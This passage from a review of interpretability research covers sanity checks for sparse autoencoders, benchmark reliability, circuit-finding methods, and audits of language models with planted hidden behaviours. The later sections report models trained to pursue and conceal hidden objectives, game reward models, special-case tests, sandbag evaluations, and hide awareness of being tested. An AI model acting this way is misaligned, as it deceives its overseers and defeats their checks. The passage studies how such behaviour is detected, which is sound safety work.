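Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. This entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and rises as the activity spreads over more. In trained models, it increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. The standard interpretability score did not reflect this difference, since a feature for a single word can be as easy to describe as one for an abstract idea.

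### Partly random autoencoders on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the language model. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each SAE had 73,728 features to describe activations of 2,304 numbers. They compared normal SAEs with three partly random ones:

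- With a frozen decoder, the directions dⱼ keep their random starting values. The researchers drew them to match the correlations among real activations.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights W stay random, so training can change the threshold for each feature's activity but not the pattern it responds to.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

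In the paper's summary, the partly random SAEs score 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These numbers take the best partly random SAE on each measure. No single one did that well on everything:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
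| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons for each measure, covering two language models, three layers and two kinds of SAE. The trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of the 30 for probing, 20 for causal editing and all 30 for explained variance. The results are therefore close rather than equal, but a probing score of 0.69 from random directions is still surprising when chance is 0.50. The researchers suggest that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any given concept by accident.

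The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly all unrelated directions are almost at right angles, with a typical similarity of about 0.02, so each direction could turn substantially towards a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The decoder can learn little under that limit, but a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a real feature.

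Some of the close results for causal editing also cannot show whether training the SAEs mattered, because the trained SAEs barely did better than making no edit. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the two other layers tested, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the partly random ones 0.48 to 0.52.

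### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features, and the target for how many should be active at once was set correctly.

When all the true features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67 percent of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Two other types did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, largely the most common ones.

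This is clear evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features. It is weaker evidence about SAEs used on real models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another. TopK's success shows that the task was possible in the simpler setting, but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one.

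### Whether SAE benchmarks are reliable

If an SAE and a partly random version get similar scores, the benchmark may be unable to distinguish them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores for the difference to be reliable.

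For an SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.016 for automated interpretability. Korznikov's group found a gap of 0.03 on both measures. This is above the interpretability threshold but below the probing threshold, so a single probing run could easily fail to show a real difference of that size. The comparison is approximate because they averaged their probing scores over three runs and used a different procedure for interpretability.

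Chanin also tested 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. A good benchmark should give higher scores to SAEs whose directions match the true features more closely. Probing mostly did so, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. But with 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE was more than 99 percent accurate on the simplest tasks, so the scores barely distinguished SAEs whose average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

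Two other tests failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which all doctors are men, and measures how much bias disappears when the experimenter deletes the SAE features most associated with gender. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether deleting a few features damages the classifier for one category without affecting related ones. At the usual setting, scores on this test had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the quality of the SAE's directions. When the experimenter deleted 500 features, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained longer.

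The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it struggled to separate similar SAEs. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against known features because the artificial data contained no language. The partly random SAEs came closest to the trained one on these same two measures.

### What a match with a random comparison shows

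A tool may get similar scores on random and trained systems because it is useless, because the score is insensitive, or because both systems contain real structure that the tool detects. Testing these explanations requires different follow-up experiments.

The evidence suggests both that Heap's random language models contain real structure and that the score is insensitive. The score fell to chance when tokens no longer had consistent representations, so it reflected some structure. But the entropy measure showed a difference between trained and random models that the score did not show. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar objection to the randomization test for saliency maps.

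When an SAE is partly random, the language model is still fully trained, and its activations contain whatever it has learned. A large set of random directions may capture enough of that information to do well on easy tests. Those tests therefore cannot show what the SAE gained from training, though the trained SAE may still be useful.

Neither critical paper rejects SAEs altogether. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn. They cite earlier studies in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one, and in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer language models. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

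Another defence is that SAE features are meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probes use five features. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best partly random one scored 0.80. They consider this gap too small to support the defence, but it is larger than the gap with one feature, which gives the defence some support. They also point out that people usually label and manipulate SAE features one at a time, which would be hard to justify if only groups had a clear meaning.

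Even an SAE that clearly beat every random comparison might not show how the model works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against taking the ability to read a concept from a model's activations as evidence that the model computes or uses that concept. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### Gradient-based attribution inside the model

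Experiments that change activations have produced more encouraging results, including for methods closely related to saliency maps. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part tests how well methods find a circuit, a small set of internal components and connections that is enough for a language model to do a task. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave away an apple, and it must name Mary as the recipient.

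To test a circuit, the experimenter gives every part outside it the activations from a different, counterfactual input. Let m be the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one. The circuit C is faithful to the full model N to the degree

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ means that the experimenter has replaced everything. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully restores the model's preference. The final score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

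Attribution patching estimates each part's effect as (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, where a is the part's normal activation and a′ is its activation on the counterfactual input. This is gradient times input applied inside the model, with the counterfactual activation as the baseline. Another version averages the gradient over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does. The information flow routes method looks for connected parts with similar activations, without using interventions or gradients.

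| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The gradient methods beat random circuits by a wide margin, and the version with Integrated Gradients did best overall. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit. On that model, the gradient methods that scored connections got 0.71 to 0.81 for ranking the correct connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance.

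Part of this success comes from using the same counterfactual activations in both the method and the test, which avoids the conflict between baseline and replacement that Cai and colleagues criticized in removal tests. When attribution patching used average activations instead, its score on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. Different and incompatible circuits can also pass the same faithfulness test because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, large networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour.

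SAEs did less well in the benchmark's other part, which tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing that one with the zero carried in 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with the model's neurons, using the same procedure to select the relevant ones. When the quantity was the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, editing neurons in Gemma-2-2B had the predicted effect 63 percent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 54 percent for SAE features. A method that learned directions specifically for this quantity reached 76 percent.

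Across the benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than neurons. No method convincingly located the carried digit. The models may not use it, or may store it in a more complicated form. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that can find nonlinear representations brought substantial improvements in a later competition based on the benchmark.

### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

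Combining an SAE with a saliency method could show which interpretable features matter for an answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), using GPT-2 Small and sentences from film reviews. They trained classifiers to predict sentiment from SAE features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' output. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

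SHAP scores, averaged over many sentences, had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of these effects. They did not significantly predict whether a feature would make GPT-2's output more positive or more negative. In the nonlinear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between saliency methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features that affect the model.

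These low correlations could reflect an error in SHAP, or the classifiers may use features that GPT-2 does not use when choosing between the two words. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on the classifiers' own output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above a randomly chosen one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion slightly changes many features, none of them enough to stand out. SHAP may therefore show users which features respond to a word that is present, but not which ones changed when a word was removed.

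## Tests of whether tools find planted behaviours in language models

Researchers now test whether tools for language models meet Casper's standard of finding unknown failures, using tests much like his trojan benchmark for image classifiers. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, another investigates the model with a set of tools, and the score is how often the investigators identify the behaviour. In the largest comparison so far, tools for examining the model's internals helped less than good prompting methods.

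### From image triggers to hidden behaviours

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after the species that biologists breed for experiments. An auditor of such a model has to describe the behaviour in its own words, rather than choose from eight options as participants did when identifying a trojan's trigger in the image benchmark. Another language model usually judges whether the description is right.

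The auditor can also talk to the model. If the model reveals the behaviour when asked, the test can't show whether the tools work, so experimenters often train the model not to reveal it. Ordinary conversation may still be enough to find the behaviour, and an internal tool is only worth having if it improves on what the auditor can do through conversation alone.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high ratings from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on artificial documents and then trained it to conceal the objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques in the audit,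 so the teams' success doesn't show how much SAEs contributed.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests.

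The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 artificial documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or with a stronger method that also penalized answers that revealed it. With 14 behaviours and four kinds of training, there were 56 models.

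The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with conversation alone and with each of 12 additional tools. Seven of the tools only prompted the model or collected its answers:

- Prefilling lets the auditor write the first words of the model's answer.
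- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a chat.
- Each of these three also came in an automated version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results at once.
- Petri, an automated testing program, supplied 50 conversations in which the model had behaved suspiciously.

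The other five used the model's activations:

- SAEs listed the features active on 50 general questions.
- The logit lens translated the activations of a middle layer into the words they would predict.
- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, described them in ordinary language.
- Two steering tools added a fixed direction to the activations, one meant to make the model more honest and the other meant to make it confess.

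| What the auditor had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models that received the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

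Across all four groups, these changes cancel to within half a point. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the poor average. The other four internal tools together score about 3 points above conversation alone, but still far below the automated prompting tools. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit in any group.

Two features of the experiment may have put the internal tools at a disadvantage. Some behaviours appear only in particular situations, but the SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles always reported on the same 50 general questions. The auditor could, however, direct the automated prompting tools with a hint. Sheshadri and colleagues had also adjusted the tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why the internal tools did worse on the other models.

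Automated text completion, one of the prompting tools, worked best on models trained on documents, where it reached 83 to 87 percent, probably because continuing a text resembles how those models were trained.

### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Some tools produced useful evidence that did not lead the auditor to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure a tool by itself, they gave its output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked it whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. This task is much easier than an audit because the judging model doesn't have to guess the behaviour first.

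One model's hidden behaviour was to write code that returned the expected answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. The auditor saw SAE features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating.

In other cases, the auditor hardly used the tool. For example, it never called text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The auditor also wasted time on misleading output, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

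SAEs clearly helped in one audit. A model trained on documents was biased against regulating AI, and the auditor found this bias in only one of 16 runs through conversation alone. Given SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, the auditor asked about AI policy and found the bias in eight runs. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with automated prefilling and text completion.

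Because of the gap, the results partly reflect how capable Claude Haiku 4.5 is as an auditor. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same SAE features, though it might also have less need for them.

### Controlling what the model reveals about itself

An internal tool can also look useful because the auditor questioned the model badly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by controlling what each model would reveal. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy followed its own random rule based on one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields.

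The auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for the same inputs, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output and Y the decision on a new input X. Zhong and colleagues proved that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the mutual information between the tool's output and the decision, given everything else the auditor knows. If the tool only repeats what the model has already explained, I is zero and accuracy can't improve. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of new information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

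| Added to the ten decisions | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when it answered truthfully. When it gave no explanation or a false one, only the gradient and a related method, relevance patching, helped consistently. Their gains were modest, and the 90 percent confidence interval around each average was about plus or minus 2 points.

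The gradient tool is a saliency map with one score per field. Zhong and colleagues examined why it worked when other tools did not. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching scores and 19 percent in gradient scores, but at most 2.3 percent in scores from the SAE tools and the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so "colour" might score high in every model whether or not the rule used it.

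This task suits saliency maps because the fields are a large part of the rule, though the maps don't reveal the thresholds. Without an explanation from the model, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 62 to 78 out of 100, but raised prediction accuracy by less than 5 points. When the rule had four fields, no method exceeded 61 percent accuracy.

### Audits that include innocent models

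Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not penalise an auditor that always suspects one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without the behaviour it tested for, which was sandbagging, or performing worse on a test than one could. Human auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged, and had to decide which ones.

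After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and mislabelled all three benign models, which had odd but harmless behaviours, as sandbagging. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, correctly indicated sandbagging in one model but also gave false alarms. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors classified two of the five correctly.

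Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the false accusations show that an auditor's success at finding planted behaviours doesn't measure how trustworthy its suspicions are.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

These tests are useful only if tools that find planted behaviours also find naturally learned ones, because the faults that matter most in practice are not planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained small language models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to mention submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models given the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

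The tools' success still varied widely. With activation oracles, an automated investigator identified the behaviour 41 percent of the time in models that had learned it directly. The rate fell to 16 percent in models that had learned it only by imitating those models' answers. It was 11 percent when the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an accidental fault might arise.

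Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model. Their best results generally required comparing the model with a copy that lacked the behaviour, and developers of real systems often don't have such a copy. Their models had only about a billion weights and harmless quirks, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models.

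*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a function, randomNum(max, min), that adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1. It usually described the output of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the error, which fell from 26 of 30 answers to one when the researchers renamed them a and b.

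They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Claude made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with access to SAEs, activation oracles or a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words and is trained so that a second model can reconstruct the activation from the description. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either model tested, even after another AI model spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

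Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to what an auditor has to find. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active internally even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. In the randomNum example, the parameter names are already in the prompt, and the auditor has to learn that they caused the error, which the tools rarely reveal. When a change did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the claims.

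The test did not allow tools to alter activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, which anyone with access to the model can check directly. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for questions that no such check can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced the model. Failure on the easier questions is still evidence that the tools would do poorly on the harder ones.

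The natural language autoencoder has done better in the paper that introduced it, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors with the tool also did better than those without it.

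Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which the tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case that the tool's suggestions were necessary, though they may still be correct.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later reduced the number of false claims in these descriptions, but found that longer training can make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside another model. The method is similar to feature synthesis for images, and it recovered the effects of planted trojans more often than searching a collection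 of existing texts. An auditor can also check each example by running the model on it, which isn't possible with a description.

Examining single neurons may also help auditors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comparing each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, though this again requires access to the original model.

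Planted behaviours are therefore probably easier for current internal tools to find than most natural ones, though not always. Taylor and colleagues point out that directly trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, because when a model arrives at sandbagging by reasoning, the plan might appear in its written reasoning.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

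In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. Both changes bring the teams closer to what Casper asked for in 2023.

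One of Lindsey's reasons, which bears on the success of prompting in AuditBench, is that auditors who rely on a model's answers and written reasoning may learn less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason Lindsey gives is that incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, have increased the need to find out why a model acted as it did.
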